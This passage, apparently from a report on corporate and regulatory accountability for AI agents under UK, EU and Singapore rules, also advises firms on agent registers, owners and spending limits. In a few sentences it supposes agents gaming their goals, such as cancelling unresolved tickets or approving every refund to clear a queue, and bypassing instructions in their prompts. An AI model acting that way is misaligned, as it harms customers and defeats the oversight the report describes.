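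Mills warns that at levels 4 and 5, regulators may find it hard to identify who was responsible for an outcome in practice, and the responsible people may find it hard to exercise control. Model opacity and drift contribute to this. A Statement of Responsibilities would still name a senior manager in these cases.

The review finds a similar problem with the Consumer Duty. At level 5, a customer may have agreed only once to everything an agent later does. The firm may then struggle to show that the customer understood what the agent was doing, or that the results were good. This could complicate both parts of a case against a manager. Under the duty of responsibility, a regulator must first prove that the firm broke a rule, then that the manager failed to take reasonable steps.

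Mills thinks the difficulty may not be permanent. Future models may be less opaque, and better testing before and after launch could help managers take reasonable steps. The review also makes a case for keeping accountability personal. A firm racing to adopt AI might treat fines as a cost of growing quickly, but its executives are less likely to see penalties against themselves that way.

The review recommended that the FCA clarify how managers can show that they took reasonable steps, and that it strengthen its expectations about evidence of control. Firms should monitor how their systems behave and continue testing them after launch. They should also have controls that detect when a system moves outside its expected bounds, and people who respond.

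These are recommendations to the FCA, whose board and executives decide whether to adopt them. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expected the regime itself to stay unchanged, with further clarification for autonomous AI.

### What the FCA published in 2026

The FCA had long resisted writing separate rules for AI. In late 2025 it told MPs that it would keep relying on existing frameworks, including the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*. Pinsent Masons' *No bespoke rules for AI, FCA re-emphasises* reports the same.

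In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance for firms by the end of the year. It wanted the guidance to explain how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI, and what level of assurance senior managers need to avoid blame for harm that AI causes.

On 2 September the FCA published what firms had told it about a narrower risk, advanced AI and cyber security. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) summarises the FCA's account of "harness engineering", meaning the environment, controls and processes that make a model's output useful and safe. The FCA didn't add any new rules or expectations.

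The FCA published the main response to the committee, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October and amended the page on 1 December. It collects examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision, its conversations with industry and its programmes to help firms test AI. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, identifies three subjects: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep important services running.

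Some of the poor practice resembles what went wrong at TSB. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA sees a risk of firms depending too heavily on their AI suppliers. A media alert in Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) lists weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring among the findings, and reports that firms were deploying AI faster than they were learning to govern it.

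A bank could have all of these weaknesses without breaking any rule that mentions AI. For example, its operations chief might assume that the lending team checks an agent's decisions, while the lending team assumes the supplier does. If the agent then turned down hundreds of eligible borrowers, the FCA could ask why neither executive had noticed that nobody was checking.

The FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, Jessica Rusu, gave an accompanying speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). LawFuel reports that she confirmed the FCA was already putting the Mills Review's recommendations into practice. Latham expects closer supervision and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the published examples and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations.

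On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA also issued a reminder that a firm and its senior managers keep their regulatory obligations when they use agents.

Albu (2026) adds in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that this applies whether the firm built or bought the system. The firm has to show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and what controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. A bank could hardly show this for a payment agent if it had tested the agent only on quiet days and didn't know what the agent would do when the fraud-checking service went down.

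Firms also have to prepare for agents they don't control. If a customer's agent contacts a bank, the bank should work out how to recognise it as an agent, what the customer has agreed to and what the agent is allowed to do. Albu reports that the FCA also wants firms to consider whether to accept an agent's payment instructions at all, and what they might owe if they do. A bank that received an agent's instruction to empty a customer's savings account would therefore need a way to check whether the customer had authorised it.

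A company may need the FCA's authorisation if its agent gives financial advice, arranges credit or provides payment services, even if it calls itself a technology provider. This could affect an AI developer that sells an agent directly to the public, but a developer wouldn't need authorisation merely because a bank had used its model.

### Are the existing rules enough?

In November, Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reported that Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the October examples do little to clarify what the FCA expects. He also thinks AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability.

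The FCA avoids detailed instructions because its rules have to cover both a bank with millions of customers and a two-person mortgage broker, and because the technology changes quickly. If it required managers to review 5% of an agent's decisions, some would review exactly 5%, even if the agent was making serious mistakes in the rest. General duties also let the FCA pursue a manager whose agent fails in a way that nobody had foreseen.

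But an executive who faces a personal fine can fairly ask for a clearer idea of what is enough. Suppose an agent approves 20,000 small loans a month and a team checks 200 of them. Whether that's reasonable depends on how the team picks the 200, how bad the errors are and how quickly the bank can correct them. A few worked examples with numbers would help the manager decide, even if the FCA made clear that other approaches could be acceptable. Mills found that firms wanted clearer guidance on reasonable steps and thought it could give them more confidence to adopt autonomous AI.

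Rundle's firm earns money by advising on these rules, and his article appeared six days before the FCA's November publication. In that publication, the FCA answered part of his complaint by naming things that firms must understand about their agents. By Albu's account, it doesn't specify how much testing or monitoring would satisfy the regulator. The Treasury Committee had asked about the level of assurance expected of senior managers, and the FCA still seems to have left much of that to the managers' judgement.

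The FCA is right that the existing duties can apply to AI agents. The PRA's reasons for fining Abarca over TSB's migration, which did not involve AI, are also relevant to anyone buying an agent today. Rundle's criticism is stronger for agents at levels 4 and 5, where a manager may have followed every published example and still not know whether the remaining oversight is enough.

### Reform and enforcement

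The government and regulators are also trying to make the Senior Managers Regime less burdensome. In July 2025 they proposed rule changes, which they planned to finalise in 2026, followed by wider reforms that need legislation. The rule changes would give firms more time to apply for approval when a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, and let them send updated Statements of Responsibilities to the regulator less often. The later reforms would reduce the number of roles that need advance approval.

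The proposed changes would keep the duty of responsibility and leave the burden of proof where it is, but they could make it harder to tell from the regulator's files who was in charge of an agent on a given day. If a firm transferred an agent from its operations chief to its head of lending in March and didn't notify the regulator until August, it would need its own dated record to show who was responsible for a failure in May.

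As of early December 2026, neither the FCA nor the PRA appears to have published an enforcement decision against a senior manager over AI. Addleshaw Goddard says parts of how the UK regime applies to AI are untested. That may change, since Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect supervision and enforcement over problems the FCA detected at more than 200 financial companies. Those problems are not necessarily all breaches, and the FCA may resolve many by telling the firm to improve.

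In 2024 the FCA and PRA fined Citigroup's London business £61.6 million for weak controls over automated trading. In May 2022 a trader there had meant to sell shares worth $58 million but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked part of it and passed the rest to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up containing hundreds of warnings without reading them all. The case concerned conventional software and the regulators penalised the company, not a senior manager, but a bank that relies on staff to approve an AI agent's actions could easily have the same weakness.

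The lack of an AI case so far is weak evidence of how strict the regulators will be, because investigations are slow. The PRA fined Abarca five years after TSB's migration. If a case about harm an agent caused in 2026 took as long, the decision would come in 2031, and the supplier would probably have replaced the agent's model several times by then.

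## Laws that require a deployer to keep evidence and report harm

Shareholders in Delaware have to prove that directors acted in bad faith, and UK regulators have to prove that a senior manager didn't take reasonable steps. If nobody has much evidence, the director or manager will probably win. Several laws, most of them European, change that. Data protection law makes the company prove that it complied. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators still have to establish a breach, but companies will have to keep the records regulators need to do so. The EU's new product liability rules let a judge presume that software was defective if its maker won't hand over the evidence.

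### Data protection puts the burden on the company

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever an agent handles information about identifiable people, as nearly every customer-service agent does. Under Article 5(1), a company must use personal data lawfully and fairly, keep it accurate and secure, and hold no more of it than it needs. Under Article 5(2), it must also be able to demonstrate that it does so. This duty falls on the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which is usually the deployer. The UK kept the same rule after leaving the EU.

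Suppose a clinic's agent emails a patient's test results to a stranger. To win a negligence suit, the patient would have to show that the clinic was careless and that the harm was foreseeable. She might fail, because Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's argument that many AI errors are not foreseeable unless the system is explainable. Under the GDPR, the clinic would instead have to show that its security was appropriate. It could use, for example, tests of how the agent chose addresses and a record of which files the agent could open.

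The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2023 that Bulgaria's tax agency had to prove its security was adequate after hackers broke into its systems and data on millions of people appeared online. The court also held that the break-in alone didn't prove the security was inadequate. People who sue must still prove that they suffered damage and that the breach of the rules caused it.

A deployer that rents its agent may need the supplier's help to produce evidence. If the supplier handles personal data on the deployer's behalf, Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract that obliges the supplier to provide the information needed to show compliance with that article. That information may not include the agent's error rate, so the deployer may have to negotiate for it separately.

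Article 33 of the GDPR also requires a company to report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company must keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't report. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches.

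A data breach is a security failure that exposes, alters, destroys or loses personal data, so many of an agent's mistakes don't qualify. An agent that overwrites patients' records may well have caused a breach, but refusing a valid refund request isn't one. The company might still have to show that the data behind the refusal was accurate.

### What the AI Act requires for high-risk systems

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must build and document the system so that others can check it. Article 16, reproduced in EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires the provider to show that the system meets the Act's requirements if an authority makes a reasoned request.

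Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Article 14 requires providers to design them so that people can oversee and stop them. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Article 19 sets a similar minimum for the provider's logs.

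A deployer could appear to meet these duties without being able to prove it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that companies often offer an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. A regulator would learn more from the name of the reviewer, the decisions that person may take, what prompts them to step in, and a record of what happened when the system went wrong. IAPP also finds that mid-sized companies usually have a record-keeping policy but often can't show that it covers a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

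If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must also report serious incidents, which the Act defines as those that lead to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination
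- serious harm to property or the environment

The deployer must tell the provider "immediately" and then the authorities. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours in its draft guidance. The Commission doesn't appear to have finalised that guidance.

Article 73 requires the provider to report most serious incidents within 15 days, deaths within 10, and serious disruption of infrastructure or certain infringements affecting people across several countries within two. The provider can send an incomplete report first. Before informing the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation into the cause. The deadline may run from when the deployer became aware of the incident, so a hospital that waited a week to call its provider could leave the provider with eight of the 15 days. A deployer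 that can't reach the provider must report the incident itself.

Financial firms can meet the Act's monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in EU financial law. According to Taylor Wessing, the draft guidance would require AI Act reports only for breaches of fundamental rights in sectors that already have equivalent reporting duties.

### Which agents are high-risk

The Act classifies a system mainly by its purpose, not by how independently it acts. Annex III lists some of the high-risk uses, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. An agent that screens job applicants is therefore likely to be high-risk even if a manager approves every rejection, while an agent that pays refunds without supervision isn't, even if it can lose the company a lot of money. Annex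 III covers AI that assesses people's creditworthiness but exempts AI that detects financial fraud.

The other route covers AI that is a listed product, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the product. According to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, toys, lifts and medical devices remain on the list, but a 2026 amendment removed machinery, which will have separate rules.

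A system used for an Annex III purpose can be exempt from the high-risk category if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. An agent that converts CVs into a standard format might be exempt, unless it also builds profiles of the applicants. The provider has to document why the system is exempt before releasing it, and authorities can ask to see that documentation.

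General-purpose agents complicate the division between provider and deployer. If a company buys an office agent for scheduling and email, and its recruiters start using it to rank applicants, the company has changed the agent's intended purpose. Under Article 25, it could then take on the provider's duties, including technical documentation, for a model it didn't build.

The 2026 amendment requires the original supplier to help in such cases by providing documentation, disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing. That could narrow the knowledge gap between developers and deployers. But the supplier does not have to do this if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, and many suppliers will presumably say this in their terms.

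### What applies in December 2026

Very little of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the classification rules and the duties in Articles 8 to 27 of the Act because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They had been due to start mainly in August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

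The status of incident reporting is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its start date as 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus didn't postpone it. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until 2027 or later. A provider therefore probably doesn't owe a report before then, though a cautious one might send it anyway. The deployer's duty to notify the provider is in Article 26, which the Omnibus did postpone.

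Some of the Act is already in force. Its bans on practices such as harmful manipulation have applied since February 2025. Companies must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the Omnibus weakened this duty. The transparency rules in Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026 (Kowalski, 2026). They require providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it's obvious.

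If a company puts an agent into service before the relevant start date, the high-risk duties apply only once the agent's design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Omnibus doesn't settle whether replacing the underlying model is a significant change. If it is, an agent whose supplier changes models every few months will soon lose this exemption.

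A company could therefore use an agent to reject job applicants today without breaching the AI Act's logging rules. It would still have to comply with the GDPR and discrimination law, and without a log it might struggle to show that it did.

### Product liability and evidence that a company withholds

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers claims by people harmed by defective products, and it treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new directive into national law.

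The directive places liability mainly on the manufacturer, and the claimant doesn't have to prove negligence. A deployer that develops an agent for its own use counts as a manufacturer. A deployer that buys an agent isn't normally liable under the directive, but it can become liable if it substantially modifies the agent outside the original manufacturer's control. If a manufacturer builds another firm's defective model into its agent, the injured person can sue both firms.

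Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. Someone whose only loss is a wrongly refused loan would have to rely on other laws.

The claimant starts with the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, Article 9 requires the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order has to be necessary and proportionate. The court can also protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which could matter if the log runs to 200,000 lines.

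If the defendant doesn't disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The defendant can try to rebut this presumption.

Suppose a photo-storage company launches an agent in January 2027 that it built to delete duplicates from customers' accounts. In March the agent deletes 9,000 of a customer's family photographs, and she pays €1,400 to recover some of them. She has the agent's message saying it had "removed duplicates" and an old backup list showing that the files were all different. When she sues, the company replies that she approved the deletion. The court finds her claim plausible and orders the company to produce the agent's action log and the record of her approval.

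If the company refuses to produce the log, the court must presume that the agent was defective. It can also presume that the defect caused the loss, because deleted photographs are the kind of damage one would expect from an agent that misidentifies duplicates. The company could still rebut these presumptions, but its best evidence would be the log. If the log showed that she had seen a list of the files and confirmed the deletion, producing it would have given the company a good chance of winning.

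The outcome is less certain if the company deleted the log after 30 days under its normal policy. Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so the company could argue that it had nothing to disclose. The customer could then turn to another presumption, which requires the court to presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the customer shows that it is likely. Judges have yet to decide such a case.

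A claimant might also use evidence about other people's agents. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 Court of Justice ruling on pacemakers, which held that every device in a group with an abnormally high failure rate could be classed as defective, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. Thousands of customers may use identical copies of an agent, so one customer's lawyer could try the same argument using the company's error statistics. The argument would be weaker for an agent that sorts photographs, because patients can expect far greater safety from a pacemaker than customers can from a storage service.

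The directive gives people three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Their right to compensation usually expires ten years after the product's release. A company that deletes its logs after six months could meet the AI Act's minimum and still have no logs left to defend itself with. But it can't keep everything, because the GDPR allows it to hold personal data only for as long as needed. The company should decide how long to keep each kind of record and write down the reason.

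### Duties on the board itself

Two EU laws on digital security place duties directly on a company's management body, which usually means its board. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Article 5 requires the board to approve and oversee the firm's arrangements for managing technology risk, and to take ultimate responsibility for them. Directors must keep their knowledge up to date, including through regular training. They also need a reporting channel through which they learn of important changes planned by technology suppliers, which might include a new model inside an agent.

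NIS2, the EU cybersecurity directive, covers sectors such as energy, transport and health. Under Article 20, boards must approve cybersecurity measures and oversee how managers carry them out, and directors must take training. Member states must make it possible to hold the board liable if the company breaches its duty to take those measures, though the consequences depend on national law.

A regulator still has to prove a breach of either law, but not bad faith. The regulator can request the minutes in which the board approved the measures and the directors' training records. Without these records, the board will struggle to show that it complied.

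Both laws also set short reporting deadlines. A financial firm must notify its regulator within four hours of classifying a technology incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It then has 72 hours to send a fuller report and another month for a final one. NIS2 requires an early warning of significant incidents within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and, normally, a final report a month after that.

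These laws concern the security and reliability of computer systems, so they cover only some of the harm an agent can do. If a bank's agent corrupted its payment records and halted transfers for a day, the bank might have to file a report by the evening. But DORA's deadlines probably wouldn't apply if the agent turned down creditworthy borrowers while every system worked normally.

### Singapore's voluntary framework

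None of these European laws was written with agents in mind. The AI Omnibus mentions agentic AI only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. Under its four parts, companies should assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, make people meaningfully accountable for it, apply technical controls throughout its life, and give users the information and training to use it responsibly.

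Unlike the AI Act, the framework assesses risk largely by what an agent can do. The factors include whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. An agent that pays refunds would therefore deserve attention in Singapore even though it falls outside the EU's high-risk category. The framework recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes or irreversible, and checks on whether that oversight works.

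The framework is voluntary, and nobody can sue a company merely for ignoring it. But a claimant could cite it as evidence of what a careful company would have done, and a company that had followed it could cite it in its defence. The company would need evidence such as its assessment of the agent and its test results, not just a policy that repeats the framework's four headings.

### Duties and deadlines

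The table covers companies that use or supply agents in the EU. Some US states also require incident reports, but from developers of the most advanced models.

| Duty | Who bears it | Evidence needed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate data protection compliance (GDPR Art. 5(2)) | Usually the deployer | Risk assessments, access limits, test results | In force; whenever a regulator or court requires it |
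| Report a personal data breach (GDPR Art. 33) | Usually the deployer | What happened, who was affected, what the company did | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Oversee and monitor a high-risk system (AI Act Art. 26) | Deployer | Named reviewer, their powers, record of interventions | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Keep a high-risk system's logs (AI Act Arts. 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | Logs that staff can retrieve | At least six months; same start dates |
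| Notify the provider of a serious incident (AI Act Art. 26) | Deployer | Time of discovery and of notice | Immediately, or 24 hours in draft guidance; same start dates |
| Report a serious incident (AI Act Art. 73) | Provider | Likely cause, risk assessment, corrective action | 15, 10 or 2 days; effect before December 2027 unclear |
| Disclose evidence in a product claim (Product Liability Directive Art. 9) | Defendant, usually the manufacturer | Logs, versions, approvals, test results | When the court orders; products released from 9 December 2026 |
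| Approve and oversee technology risk (DORA Art. 5) | Board of a financial firm | Minutes, training records, supplier reports | In force; first report of a major incident within 4 hours of classification and 24 hours of awareness |
| Approve and oversee cybersecurity (NIS2 Art. 20) | Board of a company in a covered sector | Minutes, training records | In force through national law; early warning within 24 hours |
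| Follow Singapore's framework | Any company that chooses to | Risk assessment, named people, test results | None |

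## Deciding what the agent may do and who answers for it

Much of the evidence that directors and managers need after something goes wrong has to exist before the agent starts work. A spending limit set after an agent has overspent is too late, and an owner named afterwards will look like a scapegoat. A company can prepare in six steps. It finds every agent in use, names one owner for each, writes down what the agent may do, classifies it by the harm it could cause, has someone at the right level approve it, and sets an expiry date for the approval.

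### Finding every agent

Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten specialists at companies that were expanding their use of agents. Nearly all thought a register of agents had to come first. Simple building tools let employees with no technical training make their own agents, and some companies had thousands that nobody monitored. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI, and ten interviews can't show how common the problem is. But few boards seem to have checked. In a 2025 survey of public companies from the US National Association of Corporate Directors' *Governance Surveys*, only 22.6% of 146 respondents reported an audit of where their company used AI.

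The technology department's list of approved systems won't be complete because employees also use tools that their employer hasn't formally introduced, as Nordqvist points out. The search for agents should cover expense claims, supplier invoices, the accounts that software uses to log in, and the administrator pages of agent-building tools. It should also include software the company already owns, since a supplier may have added an agent in an update. Staff will be more willing to report a tool if they can keep using it. Walker and Fallon Smith, writing in the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, say that employees go outside approved systems when those systems can't keep up with their needs. A crackdown without a quick route to approval would probably lead people to hide their agents.

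For each agent, the register should list its purpose, owner, supplier and model, the systems it can reach, the other agents it interacts with, and the date its approval expires. Interactions between agents matter because two agents with reasonable goals can still work against each other. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the current version of Singapore's voluntary framework, gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints while a revenue-protection agent blocks large refunds.

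If the search turns up an agent that nobody owns, the company should usually suspend it, but only after finding out what depends on it. An agent that has forwarded safety complaints for a year may be the only thing forwarding them.

### Naming one owner

The agent's owner is the employee who answers inside the company for what the agent does and can stop it without asking permission. According to Walker and Fallon Smith, when there is no owner, the IT department calls a failure a data problem, the data team denies responsibility, and the company's leaders call it an IT problem.

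*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about AI laboratories but applies the same questions to companies that use AI. It asks for the name of a person, because nobody can ask a committee or job title to explain a decision afterwards. It also asks for the date the arrangement began, a number that an outsider could measure, and a stopping mechanism that someone has used or tested.

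A company can meet a demand for a named owner by picking a junior analyst who watches the agent but can't change it. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against blaming one person for a whole institution's failure. An owner needs enough authority over money, staff and access to fix what goes wrong. The board can ask whether the owner could halt the agent on a Saturday night without calling anyone.

The owner doesn't have to do all the work. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, a law firm's summary, says the framework divides responsibilities among decision makers, product teams and cybersecurity teams. For a refund agent, engineers might maintain the software and the security team manage its passwords, but one person should still answer for whether the agent ought to be running.

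### Writing the mandate

The mandate is the written statement of what an agent may do, with what access, up to what limits and for whom. It should be short enough that the clerk who checks the agent's work will read it. The mandate below is for an invented online retailer that pays about 10,000 refunds a month, averaging £35 each.

| Item | Mandate for the refund agent, version 1 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay valid claims for returned or undelivered goods under the published refund policy. Paying the right person the right amount matters more than speed |
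| For whom | Retail customers of the UK website |
| Access | Read orders, deliveries, returns and the claimant's messages. Pay only the card used for the order. Write only to the claimant |
| Limit per action | £200 per refund, and never more than the customer paid. No customer may receive more than £200 in 30 days |
| Daily limit | £20,000 in total |
| Pass to staff | Claims above a limit, and any claim the agent would refuse |
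| Prohibited actions | Refusing a claim; changing orders, addresses or card details; offering compensation; creating or instructing other agents; changing its own access |
| Owner | Joanna Pike, refunds manager. Colin Reeve acts when she is away |
| Stop if | Payments reach the daily limit; any payment breaks a limit; two or more of the 50 payments in the daily sample are wrong; the supplier changes the model; the owner leaves and has no successor |
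| Restart | Only the owner or the director of customer operations may restart the agent |
| Approval | Director of customer operations, 1 March 2027. Expires 31 August 2027 |

The limits cover different failures. With only the £200 cap, an agent that made 10,000 wrong refunds overnight could lose £2 million. The daily limit reduces the largest possible loss to £20,000 in a night and £40,000 over an unattended weekend. The limit per customer stops the agent from paying a £900 claim in five parts.

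The sampling rule is a compromise between stopping the agent unnecessarily and catching errors late. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, the rate management has accepted, the rule will stop the agent by chance about once in 840 days. If the error rate jumps to 5%, the rule will stop it on about 72% of days. If the rate rises to only 1%, the rule will take about 11 days on average to stop the agent, and by then the retailer will have made roughly £1,300 of wrong payments. The owner might accept that or ask for a larger sample.

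The wording of the agent's purpose matters too. *Governing AI agents from the boardroom* (Evans, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Australian law firm MinterEllison, gives the example of a hypothetical agent that is told to cut customers' waiting times and starts cancelling unresolved tickets. Similarly, a refund agent told only to clear its queue could do so by approving every refund request.

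Staff decide refusals because a wrong refusal harms the customer, who may give up without complaining. A wrong payment costs the retailer £35, which the retailer will see in its accounts.

The £200 cap should be built into the payment system as well as written in the mandate, because a written limit alone doesn't stop the agent from exceeding it. IMDA recommends that companies enforce human approval in the surrounding system where possible, since an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt.

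### Classifying, approving and setting an expiry date

Once the mandate exists, someone can assess how much harm it would permit. IMDA's factors for this include what the agent can access and change, how complex its task is, and whether an outside company runs it.

In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, a software company, replaced its IT help-desk system with an agent. Before launch, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and requests for access. Another 30%, such as corrections to links between systems, need an engineer's approval. Dayos keeps the agent away from the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Because Dayos scored types of request, how much the agent may do alone depends on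 the task.

Dayos, which also sells the software behind the agent, counts everything in the first group as fully reversible. That's doubtful for access requests. If the wrong person gets access, an administrator can withdraw it in a minute, but that person may already have read payroll files. The classification should depend on whether anyone can undo the harm, which may be much harder than undoing the action.

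The class then determines who approves the agent. A department head could approve one that books meeting rooms. The director of customer operations might approve the refund agent after the risk team has reviewed it, and the executive committee might approve an agent that decides loan applications. The approver shouldn't be someone whose bonus depends on the launch.

Every approval should expire, because the model, the customers and the agent's tools will change. Evans and colleagues recommend time-limited permissions and a fresh assessment whenever an agent's autonomy, access or surroundings change materially. The company can enforce the expiry date by issuing the agent login credentials that expire with its mandate. Whoever renews the mandate should see the agent's error rate, every stop since the last approval, and any permissions the agent never used, so that the company can remove them.

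### What the board should decide

| The board decides | Management decides |
|---|---|
| How much financial loss and customer harm to accept from agents | Limits for each agent that keep the total within that amount |
| Which actions no agent may take on its own | How to block those actions |
| Which kinds of agent need the board's approval | Whether to approve all the others |
| Which executive answers for which area | Who owns each agent |
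| What it wants to hear about, and how soon | When to stop an agent, without waiting for the board |

To decide how much loss to accept, a board needs an estimate of how much the company could lose through its agents. In IBM's October survey, only 37% of executives said their organisation had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of the financial risk from gaps in its AI governance. Yet 56% said their organisation carries on "within agreed risk limits" when the business wants to deploy AI faster than governance is ready for. Some of these organisations may have set their limits without calculating the possible loss.

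Evans and colleagues call the actions that no agent may take alone "bright lines". They suggest decisions with significant legal consequences, actions that affect vulnerable people, and irreversible or high-value transactions above a set threshold. These categories are sensible, but a board needs to make them more precise. A refund agent deals with vulnerable people every day, usually without information that identifies them as vulnerable. An engineer could apply a rule such as "no agent may reject a claim from a customer who has told us about a bereavement, serious illness or debt", provided staff record what customers tell them.

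A board should set limits on what agents may do, because otherwise whoever builds an agent decides how much risk the company takes. But it should not approve every agent itself. A company with 300 agents on six-month mandates would need 600 approvals a year. If the board met ten times a year and spent five minutes on each approval, approvals would take up five hours of every meeting. Directors would soon approve agents with little scrutiny, and they would have less time to ask about failures. When an agent caused harm, its owner could point to the board's approval, and the directors would be judging their own decision.

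### One executive for all AI, or the head of each business area

A single AI executive gives the board one person to call. That person can apply the same standards everywhere, recruit specialists and notice when two departments' agents conflict. But a technology chief may not know whether a lending agent is treating borrowers fairly, and may have no power over the staff who check it. In a June survey by IBM (2026), two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they had to answer for AI systems they didn't fully control.

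The head of a business area knows its customers and rules, and can change how its staff work. In UK finance, that person may already answer to regulators for the area. But business heads vary in technical knowledge and have an interest in seeing the agent succeed. A sales director whose agent has doubled revenue, for example, may not look hard for customers it misled.

Most sizeable companies would do better to make business heads answer for what agents do in their areas, and have a central executive keep the register, set minimum standards and suspend any agent that falls below them. The company has to write down where each person's responsibility ends, or it will end up with the shared ownership it was trying to avoid. At the retailer, the director of customer operations would answer for a wrong refund of £150. If the agent paid out £20,000 in a single refund, the technology chief would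 also have to explain why the cap failed.

### Which board committee should oversee agents

The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that 17% of S&P 500 boards have a technology committee, up from 10% in 2018. Most companies have instead widened the job of an existing committee, usually the audit committee. In IBM's October survey of executives in Europe and the Middle East, 26% said their board had a dedicated AI committee.

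An audit committee is used to testing what managers say about controls, and it can call on internal and external auditors. Risk Management Magazine's *How Should Boards Govern AI and the Next Wave of Technology?* (2026) raises the concern that the committee's focus on risk will crowd out strategy. A separate committee has more time for both risk and strategy, though the other directors may leave all the questions to its members. It also needs members who understand AI. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), which drew on about 600 US directors, 71% said their board needed stronger AI skills. Only 27% considered specialised expertise very important when choosing a new director, compared with 81% for cultural fit.

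A company with a handful of low-risk agents can probably leave their oversight to its audit or risk committee. An insurer whose agents settle most of its claims has a better case for a separate committee. Whichever committee oversees the agents should have that duty written into its charter, since the lack of a committee charter covering airplane safety counted against Boeing's directors.

Estimates of how many companies disclose board oversight of AI vary widely. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found that only 245 of 3,048 US companies, or 8%, did so. Large companies disclose more. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026), an analysis by the investor adviser Glass Lewis, puts the figure at 54% of the S&P 100. The accounting firm EY found that the share of Fortune 100 companies disclosing it rose from 16% to 48% in a year, according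 to Cybersecurity Dive. These studies count what companies publish, so they can miss boards that oversee AI without disclosing it and include boards that disclose oversight but do very little.

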